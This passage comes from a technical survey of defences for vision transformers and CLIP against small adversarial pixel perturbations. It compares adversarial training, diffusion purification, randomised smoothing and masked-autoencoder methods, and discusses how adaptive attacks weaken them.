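Replacing an ordinary masked autoencoder with MIMIR added 1.6 points, and a stronger attack and longer fine-tuning together added nearly nine. Without the information penalty, the model pre-trained on attacked images reached 36.90% when fine-tuned with two-step PGD, so the penalty added about 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, pre-training on attacked images raised a very small transformer's accuracy under PGD by four points, and the penalty added another 1.3.

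With MIMIR, ViT-S reached 46.10% and ViT-B reached 54.28%, compared with 44.04% and 50.30% for the best competing method on the same architecture. MIMIR made little difference on stronger architectures. A large Swin transformer reached 59.68% with it and 59.56% without it, and a Base-sized Swin did slightly worse with it. These Swin differences are too small to mean much, because a figure near 55% on 5,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. However, MIMIR needed fewer epochs of fine-tuning for the Swin models.

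In an experiment relevant to every defence that relies on reconstruction, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned MIMIR's encoder on clean ImageNet images for only five epochs. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.20%, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary masked autoencoder fine-tuned in the same way. Learning to rebuild clean images from attacked ones therefore left no useful robustness in the finished classifier, and nearly all of MIMIR's robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning.

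### MIMIR under adaptive attacks

Xu and colleagues also designed two attacks that assume the attacker knows how MIMIR works. The first adds the information penalty to the usual PGD loss and changes the image to increase both. The second doesn't use the label, and instead moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output on the clean image. Both ran for 100 steps, while the standard PGD attack ran for 20. The table gives accuracy after each attack, with pixel changes of up to eight levels on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet.

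| Model | PGD | PGD with the information term | Attack on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 56.63 | 56.31 | 78.41 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 58.14 | 57.85 | 80.49 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 54.56 | 54.55 | 72.27 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 55.41 | 55.36 | 73.51 |

These two attacks provide little support for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that MIMIR withstands adaptive attacks. The first multiplies the information term by the same tiny λ as in training. It probably differs little from ordinary PGD, which follows only the signs of the gradient, because so small a term would seldom change them. The second is much weaker than PGD, so it was a poor attack on these classifiers. The ImageNet figures also look too high. Elsewhere in the paper, a ViT-S with apparently the same training has 42.44% accuracy under PGD, rather than 54.56%, and 37.22% under AutoAttack.

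A third check plots the loss against the model's weights and shows a smooth surface. This smoothness cannot rule out gradient masking, which concerns how the loss varies with the pixels.

Tailored attacks matter less for evaluating MIMIR than for evaluating a defence that cleans the image. Once the decoder is removed, the defended system is a plain vision transformer with no random part and no extra step whose gradient could fail. AutoAttack attacks this whole system, so its results are the most reliable.

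### From four levels to one

All these ImageNet models were tested at four levels, or at other budgets larger than one. True robust accuracy, $r(\varepsilon)$, cannot rise with the budget, as explained at the start. It also cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is $r(0)$. So

$$r(4/255) \;\leq\; r(1/255) \;\leq\; r(0)$$

An attack measures only the accuracy $m(4/255)$, which is at least as large as the true robust accuracy $r(4/255)$. If the attack missed adversarial images for $g$ percent of the test set, the guaranteed minimum accuracy against one-level changes is $m(4/255) - g$. For XCiT-L12 after one-step training, ten steps of PGD missed adversarial images that AutoAttack found for at least 8.4 percent of the test set, so the PGD figure would have been a poor basis for any claim about one-level changes. The value of $g$ for AutoAttack is unknown, though the checks for gradient masking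 suggest that it is small for such models.

Tests with an L2 limit can give a better minimum for accuracy under one-level changes. At 224 × 224 pixels, a one-level change has an L2 norm of at most 1.52, so a limit of 2 allows every such change. The next table gives accuracy under both kinds of attack for models trained on changes of up to four levels. Croce and Hein tested the first three models on 1,000 images, and Xu and colleagues report the other four.

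| Model | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2 norm of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, trained by Bai and colleagues | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T, trained by Croce and Hein | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 |
| ViT-S, Singh and colleagues | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| ViT-S, MIMIR | 71.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 74.1 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| ViT-B, MIMIR | 76.3 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

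The higher of the two robust figures is the better lower bound on accuracy at one level. For ViT-B with MIMIR, accuracy against any one-level change should be between about 57% and 76%, as long as the attacks were close to the strongest possible. The plain ViT-B/16 that Shao and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 5.4% at 0.77 of a level and 0.6% at 1.3 levels. Adversarial training therefore makes a very large difference at one level, even though the range for MIMIR is wide.

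The result closest to one level comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested CaiT-S36, a deep transformer, at two levels. Its accuracy was 76.05% on clean images and 56.78% under PGD. Across the seven combinations of dropout and learning-rate settings they tried, accuracy under PGD ranged from 35.60% to 56.78%, so these settings mattered more than the difference between many published methods. They give no AutoAttack result for the model, so its true accuracy at two levels may be lower.

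For a model of ViT-B's size, a cleaning defence against one-level changes must therefore exceed an accuracy of at least 57% under an adaptive attack. It starts with an advantage on clean images, since the same MIMIR encoder reaches 83.2% when fine-tuned normally. Training at four levels is more than a defender needs if the threat is one level. Training at the smaller budget should reduce clean accuracy less, and researchers have mainly done this with CLIP.

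### CLIP and the one-level test

CLIP can classify images into categories for which nobody has trained it. The user writes a short description of each class, and the text encoder turns description $k$ into a vector $t_k$. With φ as the image encoder and $T$ as a fixed scale, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), t_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), t_j)/T\big)}$$

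This is called zero-shot classification. The predicted class is the one whose description has the highest cosine similarity, and the top similarities can be close. If the correct class has a similarity of 0.27 and the runner-up 0.25, an attacker only has to close a gap of 0.02.

A one-level attack removes most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues studied this weakness in 2022, and one level then became a common limit on attacks when testing CLIP. Their defence, TeCoA, is adversarial training with the loss $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$, which teaches the image encoder to keep attacked images close to the description of the correct class. They trained on a single labelled dataset, but robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, so some of the protection carried over to classes absent from the training.

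TeCoA needs labels, and it changes what the encoder outputs for clean images, which can upset other programs that use it. FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids both problems by training the new encoder to imitate the original one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2\Big]$$

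The allowed perturbations include zero, so this loss also limits how far the output for a clean image can drift. If the maximum for some image is $d^2$, no allowed attack moves its vector further than $d$ from the original. In a linear classifier, the score difference between two classes with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ then changes by at most $\|w_1-w_2\|\,d$, whatever the task. A language model built on the original CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. However, as in all adversarial training, the attack used in training finds only an approximate maximum, so $d$ is not a guaranteed bound.

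Image–language models were one motive for this work. In 2023 Schlarmann and Hein showed that changes too faint to see, including changes of at most one level per pixel value, could alter the captions such a model writes. They pointed out that someone who publishes images could use this to give false information to people who rely on the captions. Their method needs gradients through the whole model and must be run separately for each task. Mei and colleagues, who attack only the image encoder, report that their attack takes about an eighth of the time.

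FARE may leave the patch vectors, which the language model reads, less well protected than the class vector. Mei and colleagues describe its training attack as one on the class vector, and they found that such attacks disturb the patch vectors much less than direct attacks do. They tested changes of two and four levels, so their results do not show how large any difference in protection is at one level.

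### Attacking the attack

Songlong Xing and colleagues proposed in 2025 to protect CLIP without retraining it. They observed that attacked images are "falsely stable": adding a little random noise moves the encoder's output less than it does for a clean image. Their test-time counterattack perturbs such an image again, this time to push its vector away from where the attacker put it:

$$\delta_c = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_c} \|\phi(x'+\delta) - \phi(x')\|$$

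Here $x'$ is the image as received and $\varepsilon_c$ is the defender's own budget. The method needs no label and no second network. It improved accuracy under attack on 16 datasets with little loss of accuracy on clean images, and also helped encoders already trained adversarially.

An attacker who expects the counterattack can account for it when computing the attack. At each step, the attacker runs the defence on the current image $x'$ to obtain $\delta_c$, then updates $x'$ using the gradient of the classification loss at $x' + \delta_c$, treating $\delta_c$ as fixed. This is BPDA applied to a defence that adds a perturbation. The attacker can also favour images that respond to random noise as clean images do, so that the defence does not detect them. Accuracy under an attack computed on CLIP alone is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy that the counterattack preserves against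 such an attacker.

The true figure is probably much lower, because the counterattack is an optimisation loop, a feature that RobustBench excludes. The 2022 study *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* tested a range of earlier methods that optimise something for each input. It found that none improved significantly on a fixed model once the attacks took the defence into account, and that some weakened the model they were meant to protect. The same caution applies to methods that move an image or its vector towards more probable values, such as CLIPure, one version of which uses a diffusion model.

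## 2022 to 2026: cleaning the image with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes random noise from images. Image generators run it repeatedly, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step until a picture appears. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used the later part of this process to clean images for a classifier, a method they named DiffPure. It revives the idea behind PixelDefend and Defense-GAN with a much better generative model. The defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect.

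### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure handles each image in three steps:

1. It blends the image with Gaussian noise. A time $t^*$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions: 0 leaves the image as it was, and 1 leaves almost nothing but noise.
2. It runs the diffusion model from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step the network estimates the direction in which images become more probable. The program moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
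3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The blend in the first step is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

where $x_a$ is the incoming image, $\epsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β is a rate that rises in a straight line. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the usual constants, under which β rises from 0.1 to 20 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

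On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used $t^*$ = 0.15. With those constants the integral is 0.239 and α is 0.787, so the picture keeps 89% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.461. Diffusion models usually represent colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, where one level is 2/255, so this standard deviation is about 59 levels. Restoring the picture to full contrast raises it to 66 levels. The next table gives the same figures for other values of $t^*$, along with the running times that Nie and colleagues measured for one ImageNet photograph on a V100 graphics processor.

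| $t^*$ | Noise at full picture contrast | Time for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cleaning) | 0 levels | 0.06 s |
| 0.05 | 22 levels | 5.6 s |
| 0.10 | 43 levels | 11.1 s |
| 0.15 | 66 levels | 17.1 s |

Noise with a standard deviation of 66 levels hides a one-level change to a single colour value, but it doesn't hide an attack that coordinates such changes over the whole image. If all 150,528 values change by one level, the perturbation has a length of √150,528 ≈ 388 levels. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, including the direction of the perturbation, so the attack shifts the noisy image by 388/66 ≈ 5.9 standard deviations. Someone who had both the clean and the attacked image could tell which one the noise had been added to more than 99% of the time. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would take noise of 388 levels, more than the full range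 of a colour value.

Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. The proof doesn't show that they are nearly alike at $t^*$ = 0.15. A second theorem limits the distance between the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\leq\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s$$

where δ is the perturbation, γ is half the integral above, $C$ grows with the number of colour values, and $C_s$ limits how strongly the network can push the image. At $t^*$ = 0.15 the middle term alone permits an average error of about 94 levels per colour value, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the label. It does show the trade-off that the defender faces. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the picture.

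Adding noise still leaves a trace of the attack, so cleaning works only if the reverse process removes that trace and fills in ordinary detail. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that this is DiffPure's weak point, because its diffusion model was trained only on noisy versions of clean images. They trained their model to turn noisy attacked images back into the clean originals, which raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points on average.

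### The first ImageNet results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 ImageNet photographs, using AutoAttack with changes of up to four levels per pixel value. They averaged 20 gradients per attack step to account for the random noise. The table compares their results with those of the best adversarially trained model they list for each architecture.

| Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, 4/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, 4/255 |
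|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2 | 44.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| DeiT-S | 73.6 | 43.2 | 66.5 | 35.5 |

DeiT-S, the only transformer here, shows the largest gain, partly because it was compared with a weak baseline. In the same year, the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues raised adversarially trained DeiT-S to 37.9%. With 512 images, the standard error is about two points, so the lead on ResNet-50 could be due to chance.

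DiffPure stops an attacker who is unaware of it. When Nie and colleagues computed a four-level attack against ResNet-50 alone and then cleaned the images, accuracy was 67.0%, almost the same as on clean photographs. A one-level attack computed the same way would presumably do no better.

### Attacking through the whole chain

An attacker who knows about DiffPure can include it in the gradient calculation. The blend and the diffusion network are both differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original colour values. The attacker averages this gradient over many random draws, as in EOT, and uses the average to run PGD.

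The gradient an attacker needs is hard to compute because, at $t^*$ = 0.15, the image passes through the diffusion network 150 times, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every pass in memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory among the reasons why earlier attacks failed on such defences, along with randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction and uses the same amount of memory regardless of the number of passes. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the solver makes small errors at each step, so the attack may follow a gradient that differs slightly from the defence's true gradient.

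Lee and Kim found a better gradient by using a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter chain, then tries the resulting image on the full defence. Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight levels and the same convolutional classifier each time.

| Gradient through the cleaning step | Attack | Accuracy |
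|---|---|---|
| BPDA (treats cleaning as if it did nothing) | BPDA with EOT | 81.5 |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4 |
| Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6 |
| Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.8 |

The defence was the same in all four rows. AutoAttack was much weaker than plain PGD here, although it is normally the stronger test. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the surrogate, rising from 46.8% to 62.9% when the surrogate's steps were five times as coarse.

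Li and colleagues avoided the approximation by computing the gradient through the full chain. They used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. Against 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step, DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at eight levels. They compare this with 71.3% in the original evaluation and 51.1% under Lee and Kim's method. Both of those figures match results for a larger classifier than the one in the table above. Doubling the steps or draws made no real difference, which suggests that this kind of attack had reached its limit.

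Tests like these are slow. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment that backpropagates through 30 calls of the diffusion network would take almost ten days on an A100 processor. They therefore used 20 steps of PGD on ImageNet instead of 200. ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was 38.7% at four levels, only two points below the original figure. In another ImageNet experiment, with $t^*$ = 0.2 and memory for at most ten calls of the network, accuracy was 64.8% on clean images and 19.8% under attack. They did not re-test any transformers, so the 43.2% for DeiT-S is still based on adjoint gradients and is probably too high.

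Attacks with better gradients also overturned the recommendation to combine DiffPure with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure improved adversarially trained classifiers. When Lee and Kim attacked such a combination on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 69.0% for the classifier alone to 58.2% with a cleaner at $t^*$ = 0.1, and to 53.0% at $t^*$ = 0.2. The cleaned images differed from the ones the classifier had been trained to resist, and the cleaner added too little protection to make up for this.

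Lee and Kim also attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5. This limit includes every one-level change, since such a change to a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of at most 0.22. DiffPure kept 79.5% accuracy under this attack and 91.4% on clean images. Its accuracy against one-level changes should lie between those figures, or slightly below the lower one if the surrogate missed some adversarial images. No such test covers ImageNet, where the attacker can change 49 times as many values in each image.

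### An attack that the cleaner leaves in place

In 2025 Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an attack designed for diffusion cleaning. It changes the image's low frequencies and uses a measure of perceived similarity to limit how different the image looks. *TARO* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 this attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both a DiffPure variant with a newer diffusion model and a cleaner that removes the noise in one step. Two other purifiers, including TARO itself, kept substantially higher accuracy.

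DiffBreak sets no limit on the change to a single colour value, so its 0.0% result does not apply to changes limited to one level or eight. But it points to a weakness that a smaller attack might also exploit. Photographs vary mostly in low frequencies, so a denoiser trained on them will tend to keep slow variations and discard rapid ones. In the 2021 tests, the high-frequency part of an attack affected plain vision transformers less than ResNets, and simple filters corrected the transformers' predictions less often. A diffusion cleaner may therefore suit convolutional networks better than transformers. The original DeiT-S results do not show this, but they come from tests that used the weaker gradients.

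### What the randomness contributes

DiffPure adds fresh noise at every step of the reverse process. When Nie and colleagues removed this noise, making the reverse process deterministic, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But when Li and colleagues attacked using full gradients, accuracy was 45.8% with the noise and 41.2% without it, so most of the original 31-point advantage had come from the poor gradients in Nie and colleagues' attack.

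*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removes the remaining uncertainty by also giving the attacker the random draws. The defence is then a fixed function, and the attacker only needs a perturbation that works for those draws. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) cite the 2024 paper's finding that random purifiers can lose most of their accuracy in this setting.

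A defender can keep the random numbers secret, since a computer can draw new ones for each image. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know everything except these draws, and Hoang and colleagues admit that the stricter attack, in which the attacker knows the draws too, may be less practical. The EOT results are therefore the fairer estimate of how well DiffPure would work in use. The stricter test helps explain how the defence works. If knowing the draws ruins the defence, then a single pass doesn't reliably remove the perturbation, and much of the protection comes from forcing the attacker to find one perturbation that works for many different passes.

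### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies that Shao and colleagues tried in 2021, turns noise into a proof. If the correct class wins a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a shift that is short compared with the width of the cloud can carry only a limited share of them across a boundary.

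The radius must be at least 1.52 to cover every one-level change to a 224 × 224 image, but papers usually report results for a radius of 0.5. That radius covers a full one-level change to at most 16,256 of the image's 150,528 values, or about 11%. The formula gives the share of votes each radius requires.

| σ on the 0–1 scale | σ in levels | Votes needed for a radius of 0.5 | Votes needed for a radius of 1.52 |
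|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 97.7% | all but about 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 0.5 | 128 | 84.1% | 99.88% |
| 1.0 | 255 | 69.1% | 93.6% |

In practice the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the correct label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 99.993%, and can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A limit of this kind probably explains why the certified accuracies that Shao and colleagues measured dropped to zero at a radius of 0.9. Guarantees for one-level changes therefore need noise of around 128 levels or more, and an ordinary classifier recognises very little in images that noisy.

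In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues put a ready-made diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove that noise in a single step. The classifier was BEiT, a large vision transformer, and neither network needed retraining. To use a diffusion model this way, the defender has to find the time at which its own noise matches the noise of the smoothing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who borrow the procedure, give the condition:

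$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

For DiffPure's ImageNet setting, this gives σ ≈ 0.26 on the 0–1 scale. That is close to the value in the first row of the table, where no practical number of samples could certify a radius of 1.52.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified about 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, and about 38% at 1.5. The second figure is more relevant to a one-level attack, but it is slightly too favourable because the required radius is 1.52. If the defender adds the noise at 256 × 256 pixels, the size the common ImageNet diffusion model was built for, the required radius rises to 1.74.

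BEiT's certified accuracy of somewhat under 38% is hard to compare with the roughly 57% that the adversarially trained ViT-B of Xu and colleagues kept under attack. The 57% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the certified figure is a lower bound, apart from the small chance of error in the vote. The certificate also covers far more than one-level changes, so BEiT's true accuracy at one level may be much higher.

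Certification takes a lot of computing time. Based on measurements by Nie and colleagues, one call of the ImageNet diffusion network takes about 0.11 seconds on a V100, so certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies would take about three hours if the copies ran one after another.

### Smoothing the attention maps

Hu and colleagues use the same procedure to keep a vision transformer's attention steady, so that people can rely on it as an explanation. Their definition of faithful attention sets two conditions for every image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of the original $x$. The first concerns the $k$ patches that receive the most attention, $T_k$:

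$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k} \geq \beta$$

If $k$ is 10 and β is 0.8, at least eight of the ten most important patches must stay the same. The second condition limits how much the label probabilities may change. Hu and colleagues need both because attention weights can keep their order while their sizes change enough to alter the prediction.

Denoised Diffusion Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model and gives the result to the transformer. It can repeat these steps up to 100,000 times. In tests on ViT, DeiT and Swin models, its maps and predictions reportedly withstood perturbations better than those of competing methods.

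The proofs offer little at one level unless the noise is heavy. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1. If the image moves by a distance $d$, the average of any such quantity over the noisy copies can change by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For a full one-level change and the noise that DiffPure uses on ImageNet, this limit is 0.997, which rules out almost nothing. With σ = 1 it is 0.55. A better guarantee requires further information about the particular image, such as a large gap between the tenth and eleventh most important patches.

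One-level attacks may also seldom shift the attention maps that smoothing is meant to steady. Kim and colleagues found that, at about 50 decibels, the rollout maps of an undefended DeiT-S stayed highly correlated with the clean ones. Steadier maps would help against larger or more targeted changes that move attention. They would not help detect an attack like AdViT, which changes the label without changing the explanation.

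### Cleaning the vector, or searching for a better image

CLIPure, which Mingkun Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, runs the attacked image through CLIP's image encoder and then cleans the resulting vector. It adjusts the vector to make it more probable as the representation of a real photograph. One version estimates that probability with a diffusion model of CLIP vectors. The other uses the cosine similarity between the image vector and the vector of an uninformative caption such as "a photo of a", and needs no generative model. Both versions take far less computation than cleaning pixels, because a CLIP vector has hundreds of numbers and an image has 150,528.

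Zhang's group reported that CLIPure was more accurate on ImageNet than the best adversarially trained models in tests with pixel changes of four levels. But CLIPure acts only after the perturbation has passed through the whole encoder and may have moved the image's vector close to the description of a wrong class. The method then has to detect the perturbation from the vector alone. Both CLIPure and the test-time counterattack on CLIP need the kind of re-test that Lee and Kim gave DiffPure.

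PurSAMERE, by Hoang and colleagues, works on pixels but contains no randomness at test time. It relies on the observation that a denoiser reproduces typical images better than unusual ones. For a candidate image $x$, the method adds noise, lets a network $D$ estimate the clean image, and measures how far the estimate is from $x$:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\,\big\|x - D(x+\sigma\Xi)\big\|^2$$

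where Ξ is Gaussian noise. PurSAMERE searches within a fixed distance of the incoming image for the candidate with the lowest error, and prefers candidates whose neighbours also have low errors. It uses the same noise samples every time, so an image always gives the same result, and the attacker may know the samples. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, also optimise the incoming image, but with a masked autoencoder.

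Hoang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the search approaches a local peak of probability as σ shrinks. If the clean and the attacked image lead to the same peak, the perturbation disappears. An attacker will look for images on the boundary between the regions that lead to different peaks. Hoang and colleagues illustrate their method in one dimension with peaks at 0.25 and 0.75. With a wide enough search, a value of 0.498 would move to 0.25, and 0.502, one level higher, would move to 0.75. A photograph has many more dimensions, and nobody knows how many photographs lie within one level of such a boundary.

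They report significant gains over earlier purifiers against attackers who know the full defence. Such results are easier to repeat because there is no randomness to average out. But an attacker still has to differentiate through a search, and that differentiation can go wrong much as the adjoint method did.

### The price at one level

Cleaning with DiffPure takes 17 seconds per photograph, 276 times as long as classification alone. Much of that time may be unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared 100 reverse steps with a single one, using the version of the process that adds no fresh noise. With one step, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.5% to 91.8%, and accuracy at eight levels stayed at about 41%. If the same held on ImageNet, cleaning would take about a tenth of a second. One step was not enough for the version that adds fresh noise, which classified only 17.6% of clean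 images correctly.

The loss on clean images is harder to avoid. DeiT-S classifies 79.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly without cleaning and 73.6% after cleaning with DiffPure. Some researchers have tried to preserve detail by steering the cleaned image towards the incoming one. Lee and Kim tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight-level pixel changes. Without steering, accuracy was 87.7% on clean images and 38.4% under attack. Steering by SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, raised clean accuracy to 93.8% but reduced accuracy under attack to 6.9%, because it preserved the perturbation along with the detail. Cleaning helps even less if the classifier depends on faint traces. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragile Reconstruction* that diffusion cleaning failed to protect detectors of computer-generated images, which look for tiny reconstruction errors.

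A defender concerned only with one-level changes could use less noise. DiffPure used 66 levels of noise against four-level attacks, and scaling that in proportion gives about 17 levels for one-level attacks, or $t^*$ ≈ 0.036. Cleaning would take about four seconds per photograph, and clean accuracy should be higher, since it falls steadily as $t^*$ grows. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes setting the noise for each image separately, based on how strongly the diffusion network would change that image. An attacker could then try to make an altered image look as if it needed little noise.

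Whether DiffPure at its published setting is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Let $c$ be the accuracy it costs on clean images, $a$ the accuracy of the undefended model under attack, and $r$ the accuracy with cleaning under attack. If every error counts the same, cleaning pays when the share of attacked images exceeds

$$q = \frac{c}{c + r - a}$$

For DeiT-S, $c$ is about 6 points, and $a$ is about 5% at one level, based on the earlier AutoAttack results. The value of $r$ at one level is unknown. If it is 40%, cleaning improves overall accuracy only when attackers have altered more than about one image in seven. If it is 20%, the threshold is more than one in four. Even if cleaning undid every attack, the threshold would be about one in twelve. A service that receives mostly unaltered photographs would make more mistakes with DiffPure than without it, though it might accept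 the extra mistakes if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary error.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount without the delay. The ViT-S that Xu and colleagues trained with MIMIR has essentially the same architecture as DeiT-S, and it does better against four-level pixel changes than DeiT-S behind DiffPure. DeiT-S with DiffPure is better only in clean accuracy, where it leads the ViT-S's 71.0% by less than three points, and it takes an extra 17 seconds per photograph.

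## 2022 to 2026: masked autoencoders as a defence

Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, which gives defenders another way to rebuild an attacked image. They need only one pass through the network, whereas DiffPure needs many. Researchers have used them to pre-train classifiers on noisy images, to detect attacks by comparing an image with its reconstruction, and to repair attacked images before classification.

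### How a masked autoencoder rebuilds an image

The standard version uses the same encoder as ViT-B/16. Each training step on a 224 × 224 image proceeds as follows:

1. The program cuts the image into 196 patches and hides 147 of them (75%), chosen at random.
2. The encoder turns the 49 visible patches and a CLS token into vectors. It receives nothing from the hidden patches.
3. The program inserts a learned placeholder, the mask token, at each hidden position.
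4. A smaller transformer, the decoder, relates all these vectors through attention and predicts the colour values of the hidden patches.

Training minimises the average squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the prediction for patch $x_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2$$

This pretraining needs no labels. To make a classifier, researchers discard the decoder, add a classifier head and fine-tune the encoder on labelled images with every patch visible.

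Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, applied 100 random masks to the same image and found that the encoder's average patch vector kept nearly the same direction and length each time. They also found that attention covers long distances from the first layer on, averaging roughly 80 to 120 pixels in all heads.

Hiding a patch removes any change an attacker made to it. A one-level change to the 49 visible patches has an L2 norm of at most 0.76, half the maximum for the whole image. But the decoder predicts every hidden patch from the visible ones, so the remaining perturbation can spread across the whole reconstruction.

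### Pre-training, and a test at one level

DMAE (Wu et al., 2022) and NIM (You et al., 2023) train an autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise added to the training images. DMAE pre-trains an encoder to tolerate this noise, which makes it suited to computing certified accuracy, since that uses noisy copies of each image. NIM uses the pre-trained model to remove adversarial noise. Dou and colleagues say that DMAE has limited effect on adversarial perturbations and that NIM leaves room for improvement, though they were promoting a competing method.

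Without added noise, this kind of pre-training seems to make a classifier easier to attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked five ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet with changes of half a level and one level. One model had ordinary supervised training, and the others were pre-trained as a masked autoencoder or with MoCo v3, BEiT or PeCo. MoCo v3 trains an encoder without labels and without hiding patches. BEiT and PeCo hide patches as a masked autoencoder does, but predict a code from a fixed vocabulary for each hidden patch instead of its colour values. The table gives accuracy in percent under 20 steps of PGD.

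| Pre-training | Clean | PGD, half a level | AutoAttack, half a level | PGD, one level | AutoAttack, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The masked autoencoder did worst under PGD at both budgets. No model had more than 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at one level, so the choice of pre-training makes no practical difference against a strong attacker.

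Huang and colleagues attribute the masked autoencoder's vulnerability to its training target. They argue that predicting exact colour values requires an encoder to learn fine texture, which makes it depend on the medium and high frequencies that attacks usually change. When they removed these frequencies from clean images, the masked autoencoder lost more accuracy than the other models. Its gradients were also larger at those frequencies.

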